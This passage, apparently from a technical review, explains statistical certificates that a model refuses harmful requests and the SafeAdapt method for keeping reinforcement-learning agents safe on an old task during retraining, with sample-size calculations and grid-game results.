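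With 10,000 examples and β = 0.01, the margin is about 1.5 percentage points, so a tolerance of 10% requires a certified error of at most 8.5% on the sample. With 100 examples, the margin is about 15 points, which is larger than the tolerance, so no certificate is possible.

Suppose a model may comply with at most 2% of harmful requests. By this formula, 99% confidence requires at least 5,757 sample requests, even if the bounds prove that every network in the box refuses all of them. An exact calculation for that case requires only 228, so the formula is very cautious here. With either calculation, the certificate applies to requests like those in the sample and would not cover a new kind of jailbreak.

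The examples also have to be separate from those used to choose the box, because the search favours boxes that happen to do well on the data it uses. The paper calls for held-out examples, but its published pseudocode runs the search on the training data. A developer following the pseudocode would need a fresh sample for the final certificate.

### Certified updates for agents

Checking every relevant situation, when that is possible, eliminates sampling error. In *SafeAdapt*, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) used this to extend locally invariant domains to reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error which action to take. They assume that someone can label every action that might lead directly to danger, such as stepping towards a hole in the ice. The agent's most probable action must be safe in every state where a dangerous one exists.

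That requirement changes in jumps, so the search uses a stricter condition. If M actions are safe in a state, their total probability must exceed M/(M + 1). With two safe actions and one dangerous one, the total must exceed 2/3. At least one safe action then has a probability above 1/3, and the dangerous one has less than 1/3, so the most probable action is safe. Some safe agents fail this test. An agent with probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15 for the safe actions and 0.40 for the dangerous one would choose a safe action, but its total of 0.60 is below 2/3.

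SafeAdapt finds a box of weights in which the condition holds in every such state, then clips the weights back into the box after each training step. The table shows averages over ten runs in two small grid games. The first two columns of results are for the old task.

| Game and method | Risky states handled safely | Games played safely | Reward on new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, ordinary training | 88% | 10% | 1.00 |
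| Frozen Lake, EWC | 94% | 60% | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Poisoned Apple, ordinary training | 93% | 100% | 0.96 |
| Poisoned Apple, EWC | 93% | 100% | 0.86 |
| Poisoned Apple, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.96 |

After ordinary training in Frozen Lake, mistakes in 12% of the risky states were enough to make 90% of games unsafe. SafeAdapt prevented this without reducing performance on the new task. In Poisoned Apple, none of the agents ran into danger during play, so the certificate protected against mistakes in states they did not visit.

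The guarantee requires a finite list of states and an agent that always takes its most probable action, because an agent that samples from its action probabilities could still take a dangerous action. The guarantee covers only the old task. SafeAdapt's performance on the new task fell modestly on an 8 by 8 version of Frozen Lake. Anisimov and colleagues expect the interval bounds to become more conservative in larger networks. They suggest using tighter bounding methods, which take more computation, or probabilistic certificates where a strict proof is infeasible.
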